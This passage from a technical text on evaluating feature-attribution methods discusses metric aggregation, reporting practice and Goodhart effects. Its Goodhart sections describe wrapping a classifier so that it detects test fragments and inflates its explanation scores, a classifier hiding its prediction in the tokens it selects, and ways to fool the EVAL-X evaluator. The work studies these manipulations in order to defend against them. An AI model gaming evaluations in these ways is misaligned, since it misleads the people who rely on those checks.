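| 0.80 | 0.553 | 0.540 | Leave-one-out |

At w = 2/3, a given improvement in deletion counts twice as much as the same improvement in insertion. We can't determine from facts about the model whether it should. Someone trying to disable a feature might accept this weighting, but someone looking for a short list of sufficient features would not.

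Equal weights don't avoid the decision about how much each metric should count, because normalisation can change the weights' effect. Suppose a benchmark rescales each metric so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1. If it compares only leave-one-out and Shapley, each scores 1 on one metric and 0 on the other, so they tie. Now suppose the benchmark also includes a poor attribution that ranks the features b, c, a. Its deletion area is 0.700 and its insertion area is 0.500, so it comes last on both metrics. The rescaled averages become 0.83 for leave-one-out and 0.93 for Shapley, which breaks the tie even though neither attribution has changed.

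Averaging ranks instead of raw scores removes differences in scale between metrics, but the result still depends on which methods are compared and which metrics are included. Leave-one-out beats Shapley on three of the six removal scores calculated earlier for the three-feature model and loses on the other three, so both have an average rank of 1.5. If we add the add-one attribution to the comparison, leave-one-out appears better, with an average rank of 1.83 to Shapley's 1.92. If we then include insertion as a seventh metric, Shapley leads by 1.86 to 2.00.

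The same thing can happen in a real benchmark. LATEC keeps faithfulness, robustness and complexity apart, but someone might want to combine them. The table shows approximate average ranks on images, calculated from the published ranks, with lower values better:

| | Expected gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (11 metrics) | 5.7 | 8.7 |
| Robustness (6 metrics) | 4.2 | 8.3 |
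| Complexity (3 metrics) | 17.0 | 3.0 |
| Average over all 20 metrics | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| Average over the three properties | 9.0 | 6.7 |

Expected gradients ranks first if every metric counts equally, but integrated gradients ranks first if every property does. Counting every metric equally gives faithfulness almost four times the weight of complexity, only because researchers have invented more metrics for it. Near-duplicate metrics also distort the weighting within a property. If five metrics in a benchmark are as closely related as the five in *DocXEval*, averaging them with a sixth counts nearly the same result five times.

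An average can also hide a large disagreement. One LATEC method for transformers combines attention weights with a relevance score passed back through the network. On images, it ranked first on three faithfulness metrics and 16th or 17th on three others. Its average rank was about 7.5. DeepLIFT had the same average, with ranks from 2 to 14. Anyone choosing between the two would want to know which metrics gave each method its high and low ranks. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the first method works only on transformers, while DeepLIFT's ranks also include results from two convolutional networks.

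Klein and colleagues recommend taking the median score for each combination of dataset and model, averaging these medians, and ranking the methods separately on each metric. They then report the mean and median rank with the standard deviation. Including the standard deviation is an improvement because it shows when a method's rank varies widely across metrics, but the mean still depends on which methods and metrics are included. A study that publishes a weighted score should also give the range of weights for which the winner stays the same. In the example above, "Shapley wins for any weight on deletion below 2/3" is much more informative than a score of 0.600.

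No weights are needed when one option is at least as good as the others on every score and better on some. The notice naming credit history and late payments meets that condition in both columns of the earlier table. A study can report such results first, since they hold for anyone who accepts the metrics, whatever their priorities.

### Reporting a short profile

The alternative to one number is a few scores, each measuring a property that matters for the task. Including every available metric would bring back the problem of redundancy. Quantus, a popular toolkit, has over 30, according to *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026). That paper advises against using faithfulness as the only criterion, because researchers have questioned whether faithfulness metrics can be trusted. It evaluates attributions of a model's uncertainty, not of its predictions, but its argument applies more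 widely.

Gevaert and colleagues suggest choosing metrics by judgement or in a pilot study. In a pilot study, the evaluator looks for metrics that rank methods consistently and don't duplicate one another. The evaluator then discards methods that fail the weight-randomisation check, compares the rest with a baseline such as random attributions or an edge detector, and compares the best candidates in pairs. The order is sensible, but discarding every method that fails the randomisation check seems too strict, because a method can fail for reasons other than being insensitive to the model. A metric could also be consistent and only weakly correlated with the others, yet have nothing to do with the task.

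For the loan notice, a profile might contain the two reductions in the table and a check that the comparison applicant is close to the approval threshold. A score for robustness to small changes would matter if applicants with nearly identical records were likely to compare notices. Someone who must pick a single method can set minimum standards for the secondary scores and use the primary score to choose among the methods that meet them. This still involves a value judgement, but one that readers can see and disagree with.

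A profile is hard to interpret without details of how the evaluator produced it. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist, which they present as a suggestion and not as an agreed standard:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| 1 | The model, how it was trained and the exact output being explained |
| 2 | What counts as a feature, and any grouping, smoothing or rescaling of the scores |
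| 3 | The starting input or reference data |
| 4 | What it means for a feature to be absent, or how the method alters inputs |
| 5 | The path or sampling procedure |
| 6 | Which axioms the method satisfies and which it does not |
| 7 | The amount of computation, random seeds and uncertainty |
| 8 | The result of a weight- or label-randomisation check |
| 9 | At least one faithfulness metric and one stability metric |
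| 10 | Known ways in which the method can fail in this setting |

The first seven items would settle many apparent disagreements, because readers could see from them when two studies explained different outputs or used different references. The checklist has no separate item for the decision the attribution is supposed to inform, which readers need to know to judge whether the metrics in item 9 are relevant. It also doesn't require a random control.

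One of its two worked examples shows why these additions would help. It describes Shapley values for a tree-based credit-risk model with 14 features and 1,000 reference cases. For item 10, it reports a correlation of 0.71 between income and the ratio of debt to income, which is a useful warning. For item 9, it gives only an infidelity of 0.012 under random noise, with no stability metric, although the item requires one. A tree-based model's output changes in steps, so small noise may often leave it unchanged. An attribution of zero for every feature could then have a low infidelity too, and without a control the reader can't tell whether 0.012 is any better.

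## What happens when attributions are optimised for a metric

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people make it a target. Attribution metrics are vulnerable to this because they measure faithfulness only indirectly. If nobody has tuned a method to the deletion score, a low score is some evidence that the method finds features the model depends on. Once a developer has worked to lower the score, the improvement may come from something other than finding those features more accurately.

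A developer can tune the attribution, the model or the test settings. With the small model f = max(0.6a, 0.3b) + 0.4c, a developer could tune the attribution by trying all six feature orders and keeping the one that scores best. They could tune the model by changing its outputs for inputs with missing features. They could tune the settings by reporting deletion to promote leave-one-out, or insertion to promote Shapley values.

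### Searching for the best-scoring attribution

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, say that an attribution e* "solves" a metric m for an input x if no other attribution scores higher:

$$m(x, e^*) \ge m(x, e) \quad \text{for every } e$$

They then ask why anyone who accepts the metric as a measure of quality should use LIME or SHAP instead of e*, the attribution that optimises it. For some metrics, e* is already known. Occlusion, for example, always gets the best possible score on the metric that correlates attribution scores with the drop in the model's output when each feature is removed on its own.

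Solving comprehensiveness and sufficiency takes a search. The film-review sentences in their experiment average 19 words, which can be ordered in about 10¹⁷ ways, so Zhou and Shah use a beam search like the one Edin and colleagues used for normalisation, keeping the 100 best partial orders at each step. The table shows the results for a RoBERTa model, with the last column subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness:

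| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Random control | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

LIME's score was already about 90% of the way from the random control's score to that of the best order the search found. On these sentences, one order did best on both metrics, but that isn't true in general. In the small model, the best order is c, a, b for deletion and a, c, b for insertion.

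The search finds only a ranking, so the sizes of the scores mean little. Zhou and Shah number the words by rank, then shift the numbers so that their signs match occlusion as well as possible. In the small model, the scores are 2 for a, 1 for c and 0 for b. A reader might conclude that a matters twice as much as c, although their Shapley values are 0.45 and 0.4.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) had already searched for explanations that optimise the same two metrics. Its explanations mark each feature as important or unimportant instead of ranking the features.

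Such a search could overfit the metric and do badly on similar ones, or it could find words that trick the model rather than words the model normally relies on. Zhou and Shah report that their search did well on average on several other metrics and was competitive on tests with known answers, and that they found no strong evidence that the search was tricking the model. The known-answer tests are the better evidence, because the other metrics also remove or add words and would share many of the same flaws.

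They also point out that, conversely, someone can define a metric on which any given attribution method is unbeatable, such as closeness to that method's own output. Being optimal on a metric therefore matters only to the extent that the metric itself is good.

### Networks trained on the metric

A search has to run the model many times for every input. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, avoid this by training a second network to produce the attributions. Their method, Ra-NEM, repeats these steps over 10,000 images:

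1. The second network reads the explained network's internal representations of an image and gives each pixel a score.
2. The training program picks a random number k and keeps the k pixels with the highest scores, after adding some noise to the scores so that it tries different selections.
3. It fills in the other pixels with zeros, a blurred copy of the image or random noise, and runs the explained network on the result.
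4. It adjusts the second network to make the original class more probable, and leaves the explained network unchanged.

Write gₖ for the output with the top k of N pixels present. Because every k is equally likely, the average output over a random set J of values of k estimates the insertion area:

$$\text{insertion} \approx \frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{k\in J} g_k$$

Møller and colleagues argue that this also optimises deletion, but their formula for the deletion curve removes the least important pixels first. The usual deletion test removes the most important pixels first, and its best order can differ, as it does in the small model.

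The ranking with the largest area may not give the best set of features at every size. In the model 0.6ab + 0.4c, the best single feature to keep is c, but the best pair is a and b. A ranking that starts with c can't have a and b as its top two. Møller and colleagues prove that the best ranking does give the best set at every size if each of these sets contains the smaller ones. They concede that this condition is arguably unrealistic for many models, but the training doesn't require it.

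They tested Ra-NEM on 1,000 new ImageNet photographs. The score is the insertion area with blur minus the deletion area with zeros, so higher is better. NEMt is an earlier method that also trains a second network, but to mark a small set of sufficient pixels:

| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | VGG16 | ViT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 | 0.506 | 0.494 |
| NEMt | 0.505 | 0.440 | 0.304 | 0.443 | 0.423 |
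| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 | 0.336 | 0.422 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.484 | 0.321 | 0.502 | 0.254 | 0.390 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 | 0.374 |

Ra-NEM scored highest on three of the four networks but came fifth of nine methods on VGG16. Optimising for a metric therefore doesn't guarantee the best score on it. Møller and colleagues suggest this is because Ra-NEM predicts each new map from what it learned in training, while most of the other methods work on the model's output for the image being explained.

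Some of Ra-NEM's leads are also smaller than they look. Its leads over RISE on ResNet50 and over integrated gradients on ViT were not highly significant. Five more training runs for ResNet50 with the same settings gave scores between 0.581 and 0.602, all below the 0.607 in the table. Its typical lead over RISE on that network is probably closer to 0.02 than 0.04.

#### How independent the other scores are

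Ra-NEM also did well on three metrics that its training did not explicitly target. One of them, minimal deletion, measures how much of the image must be removed before the predicted class changes. On ResNet50 the average was 17% for Ra-NEM, 24% for RISE and 31% for integrated gradients. This adds little to the main result, because minimal deletion removes the top-ranked pixels first, as the deletion test does. Minimal deletion also replaced those pixels with zeros, one of the three fillings used in Ra-NEM's training.

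The robustness result is more independent, but it isn't about faithfulness. Ra-NEM's maps changed least on average when the researchers slightly altered the input.

In the weight-randomisation check, the correlation between Ra-NEM's maps before and after randomisation was only 0.051, so the maps clearly depend on the explained network. This doesn't rule out a learned shortcut such as outlining the object, although Møller and colleagues infer that Ra-NEM has not learned one. Ra-NEM reads the explained network's internal representations, which random weights would scramble, so even a program that used them only to outline objects would produce a different map.

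The most reassuring evidence comes from an experiment on ConvNeXt that varied the fillings used in training. A version trained only with random noise scored 0.465 on the test with zeros and blur, almost the same as the version trained with all three, which scored 0.468. Ra-NEM therefore doesn't seem to depend on quirks of a particular filling, but it could still be exploiting something common to all insertion and deletion tests.

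#### A tuned lead that shrank on another test

Schinagl and colleagues' method, AHA, also trains a network on the insertion and deletion areas. To keep the network from learning fine patterns that exploit weaknesses of the explained model, they rank square regions of varying size and position instead of individual pixels, and penalise isolated peaks. These precautions are sensible, but they also suggest that the best-scoring map is not always the one people want.

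They compared AHA with three other methods on 5,000 photographs, using a vision transformer. MDA optimises similar metrics separately for each image, while TIS and ViT-CX are not tuned to them. ROAD, which replaces removed pixels with noisy averages of their neighbours, was not part of AHA's training. Higher is better in both columns:

| Method | Insertion minus deletion | ROAD, least important first minus most important first |
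|---|---|---|
| AHA | 0.716 | 0.555 |
| MDA | 0.624 | 0.498 |
| TIS | 0.565 | 0.543 |
| ViT-CX | 0.486 | 0.463 |

The gap between the two untuned methods is almost the same on both tests, at 0.079 and 0.080. But AHA's lead over TIS falls from 0.151 to 0.012, and MDA goes from ahead of TIS to behind it. Most of the tuned methods' gains on the first test therefore did not carry over to the second. ROAD has its own bias towards compact regions, so it doesn't show which method is the most faithful.

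AHA did much better than TIS on a magnitude-aligned score (0.471 versus 0.230), but this is a weaker check because the score is built on insertion and deletion curves.

### Mixing attributions to lower infidelity

A developer can also optimise a mixture of existing attributions. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, give each attribution φⁱ a weight wᵢ. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. For each prediction, a solver finds the weights that minimise infidelity, the average squared error in predicting how far the output falls after a random change I. The infidelity of the mixture φ̄ is

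$$\text{infidelity}(\bar\phi) = \sum_i w_i\,\text{infidelity}(\phi^i) - \sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}_I\left[\big(I^\top(\phi^i-\bar\phi)\big)^2\right]$$

The last term measures how much the attributions disagree, and it can't be negative. A mixture is therefore at least as good as the weighted average of its parts.

In the three-feature model, an equal mixture of leave-one-out and add-one happens to be the Shapley attribution. When the test removes two features at a time, leave-one-out has an infidelity of 0.030 and add-one has 0.090, for an average of 0.060. Subtracting the disagreement term of 0.045 gives the mixture's infidelity, 0.015. Reducing add-one's weight to one third lowers the infidelity to 0.010, with scores of (0.4, 0.1, 0.4). The best mixture depends on the test as well as the model. If the test removes one feature at a time, leave-one-out has zero infidelity by itself, and the best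 weight for add-one is zero.

Decker and colleagues chose the mixture's weights using 50 random changes and evaluated it on 200 new ones. When choosing the weights, they replaced removed pixels with a blurred copy of the image. The gain evidently did not depend on blur, because on ResNet18 the mixture also had lower infidelity than the best single method with zeros (2.82 versus 3.14) and with the image mean (2.78 versus 3.10).

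On ROAD, however, the mixture tuned for faithfulness did worse than guided backpropagation. Removing the 10% of pixels ranked highest lowered the model's score by 2.66 for the mixture and by 3.09 for guided backpropagation, which also did better when 20% or 30% of the pixels were removed. A mixture tuned only for robustness did best, with a fall of 3.36. These results don't show whether ROAD is rewarding smoothness here or infidelity is missing something that ROAD detects.

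Tuning for faithfulness also made the attributions more sensitive to small changes in the input. On VGG16, sensitivity was 0.644 for the mixture tuned for faithfulness, 0.596 for a simple average of the methods and 0.424 for the mixture tuned for robustness, where lower is better.

### Changing the model instead of the attribution

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) improved comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without improving the explanations. They wrapped a text classifier in a program that recognises whether its input is the complete text, only the highlighted words or only the remaining words. The program returns the classifier's usual output for complete texts and whatever confidence gives the best score for the other two.

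This works because a text missing a tenth or nine tenths of its words looks different from an ordinary one. A model can be accurate on ordinary texts whatever it does with such fragments, but the metrics depend on its outputs for them. In the three-feature model, if every real applicant has feature c, the four inputs without c occur only in tests. If the model's outputs for those four inputs were changed to zero, removing c would lower the output by 1.0 instead of 0.4, and no applicant would be affected. If some applicants did lack c, the same change would alter their predictions and someone might notice.

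The researchers highlighted 10% of the words in each film review in the Movies dataset. They reverse the usual sign of sufficiency, so higher is better for both metrics:

| Highlighted words chosen by | Comprehensiveness before | After | Sufficiency before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
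| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.06 | 0.12 |

After the change, random words scored far higher on comprehensiveness than LIME had before it, and the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, stayed at 92.4. The paper prints identical results for random words on a second dataset, BoolQ, so one of the two sets may be a copying error. The increase on the fact-checking dataset FEVER was even larger, from 0.04 to 0.91. Hiding the change lowered F1 by up to 1.5 points on FEVER and another dataset, because the program sometimes misclassified a complete text as a fragment.

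Hsia and colleagues say that the explanations of ordinary texts also stay essentially the same. This is easy to accept for attention, which comes from a single run on the complete text, but less obvious for LIME. LIME runs the model on texts with words missing, so its result depends on how the program handles such texts.

Something similar could happen by accident. If a new training technique makes a model less confident about incomplete texts, its comprehensiveness score will rise even if the explanations are no better. This is another reason to be cautious about studies that use removal scores to claim that one model is easier to explain than another.

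Training on randomly masked texts helps an honest developer, but it can't stop someone from adding such a program afterwards.

#### A separate evaluator can also be fooled

EVAL-X, by Jethani and colleagues, tests classifiers that first select some tokens (words or punctuation marks) from a text and then classify it from those tokens alone. Such a classifier can encode its prediction in the selection, for example by selecting a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one, even though the punctuation isn't evidence for the label. To detect this, EVAL-X trains a separate evaluator on randomly masked texts with their true labels. If the evaluator can't recover the label from the selected tokens, the classifier is probably using them to encode its prediction.

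Hsia and colleagues found two ways to game the evaluator. The first selects the words that occur most disproportionately in training texts with the predicted label. With only ten words per review, the evaluator was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the original classifier. This 8.8-point drop was within the 10-point limit they used to identify cheating. The second requires access to the evaluator, which is used to find words it classifies correctly, and needs only one word per text.

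The first method is less clearly a cheat than the second. Words that are typical of positive reviews are evidence that a review is positive, and DFAX, which won Li and Ting's deletion comparison, selects features in much the same way. But the selection uses nothing from the classifier except its predicted label, so it can't show how the classifier reached its decision. An explanation that is true to the data can therefore score well on EVAL-X without revealing anything specific about the model.

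#### Training a model so that its explanations agree

A developer can also change how a model treats ordinary inputs. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) train a network both to predict accurately and to have similar gradient and integrated-gradients attributions. On California housing data, the share of feature pairs that the two methods ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Between SmoothGrad and LIME, which the training did not use, it rose from 56% to 79%.

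The agreement carried over to other methods probably because the network became more like a linear model, where the methods' attributions differ less. In the small model, for example, lowering b's coefficient from 0.3 to zero makes leave-one-out, Shapley and add-one all give (0.6, 0, 0.4). It also changes the model's predictions, since an input with only b now gives 0 instead of 0.3.

Schwarzschild and colleagues report a loss of accuracy, of under two percentage points in an example on electricity data. They also say that agreement alone doesn't make a model more interpretable. Someone who wants a simpler model may find the loss acceptable, but the higher agreement is not evidence that any of the attribution methods has improved.

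### Choosing the settings that favour a method

The test is the easiest thing to tune, because it can be changed without changing the attribution or the model. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, list four choices that a typical removal test leaves open: how many features to remove at a time, what to replace them with, how to reduce the curve to one number, and whether to rescale the attributions first. With three reasonable options for each, an evaluator could choose among 81 versions of the test.

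They show what one of these choices can do on handwritten digits, where lower scores are better:

| Method | Removed pixels become noise | Removed pixels become blurred |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |

LRP goes from last place to first between the two columns. Both replacements are common in published work, so a paper that reported only one column would look normal. An evaluator still couldn't use this choice to make every method win, since Kernel SHAP ranks first in neither column.

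Wickstrøm and colleagues treat this as an optimisation problem. An evaluator can look for the setting that maximises one method's score, or for the one that maximises its score minus the scores of its rivals:

$$\max_{s}\;\Big[F_s(m) - \sum_{m'\neq m} F_s(m')\Big]$$

Here F_s(m) is the score of method m under setting s, and higher scores are better. When there are many rivals, a setting that lowers all of their scores can do better on the second goal than one that raises the chosen method's score.

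The same thing can happen without any intention to mislead. A researcher whose method scores badly may suspect that the test is set up wrongly, try another replacement, and stop when the results look sensible. No correct attribution is available to show which setting is right, so the researcher may believe the last one was best.

Tests of whether an attribution map falls inside a marked region usually have at most one setting, so they are harder to manipulate, but they don't measure faithfulness.

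### When optimising a metric is reasonable

Optimising a metric can still be worthwhile. Hsia and colleagues argue that benchmarks exist to be optimised. Lowering the error rate on ImageNet, for example, took real advances in computer vision, so the effort was useful. On this view, if a simple trick can max out a metric, the metric is at fault. They hope for better definitions, and point out that researchers criticised many formal notions of privacy before settling on differential privacy.

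Optimising is also legitimate when the score measures what the user wants. In the loan example, trying all six pairs of factors was the right way to find the most useful one. Likewise, someone who wants a few words that are enough for a classifier to keep its decision should search for them. An untuned method that finds such words less often would serve that person worse.

I think both replies are right, but neither makes a tuned score good evidence of faithfulness in general. Ra-NEM's result supports the claim that its rankings do well on insertion and deletion. It is much weaker evidence that they describe the model better than RISE's rankings do, because RISE was not trained to do well on those metrics.

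Testing on new images guards against a method that has memorised its training images, but it doesn't solve this problem because a flaw in the metric affects new images too. If the deletion metric rewards scattered black dots because they disrupt the network's predictions, a method can learn to scatter dots on any photograph.

### Safeguards

The first precaution is to keep one removal rule out of tuning and use it only for testing. A developer who tunes with blur and zeros can test with noise; the ConvNeXt experiment did the reverse. For text, the evaluator can also vary the share of words removed, because a program that detects texts with exactly 10% of their words missing may not detect those with 3% or 25% missing.

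A random control is less helpful here than usual because Hsia and colleagues trained a separate detector for each method of choosing words. A detector trained on words selected using attention might not react to randomly chosen words. The random control would then score low, making attention look good by comparison.

Withholding a whole family of tests is a stronger check than withholding a single removal rule, because different removal rules can share a flaw. If a method was tuned on insertion and deletion, the final comparison could test whether its attributions help people predict the model's outputs. Zhou and Shah similarly recommend measuring how useful explanations are in practice. The withheld test stops being an independent check if a developer keeps revising the method until it passes, because the method has then been optimised for that test too.

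Evaluators need to fix the settings before anyone sees the results, and give a reason for each choice. If they have no good reason to prefer one setting, they can run several and report all of them. Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the Mean Resilience Rank, which ranks methods across many settings instead of one. If we simply average the ranks in the digit example, the gradient comes first with 1.5, LRP second with 2 and Kernel SHAP third with 2.5. Someone still has to choose which settings to include, but rigging a whole set takes more effort than rigging a single setting.

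Competing methods should also get the same amount of tuning. If one method learns from 10,000 images, the evaluator could use those images to choose the starting input for integrated gradients, the mask size for RISE and the amount of smoothing for each. Møller and colleagues did some of this by filtering noise out of the gradient-based maps, which raised integrated gradients' score from 0.374 to 0.407. They compare this with Ra-NEM's 0.607 on ResNet50. But 0.374 is the average over all four networks, and integrated gradients scored 0.397 on ResNet50, so the comparison may overstate the remaining gap.

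The last check uses a planted fault that was not used in the tuning. Schinagl and colleagues added a small white circle to every training image of sunglasses and retrained the vision transformer for one pass through the data. The model then classified every picture of sunglasses with a circle correctly, which suggests that it had learned the shortcut. AHA, trained on the earlier version of the model, missed the circle and highlighted features typical of sunglasses. When the researchers adjusted AHA for up to five steps on each image, using the new model's outputs, its maps moved towards the circle.

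AHA failed at first because its network takes only the image and the class to explain as input, so its maps can't change when the model does unless someone retrains or adjusts the network. A good score on one version of a model therefore doesn't guarantee a good score on the next. AHA's success after adjustment is encouraging, but the evidence consists of example images from one class. A fuller test would include a second model trained with circles on every class, so that the circles don't help it tell classes apart, and would check that AHA doesn't highlight them.
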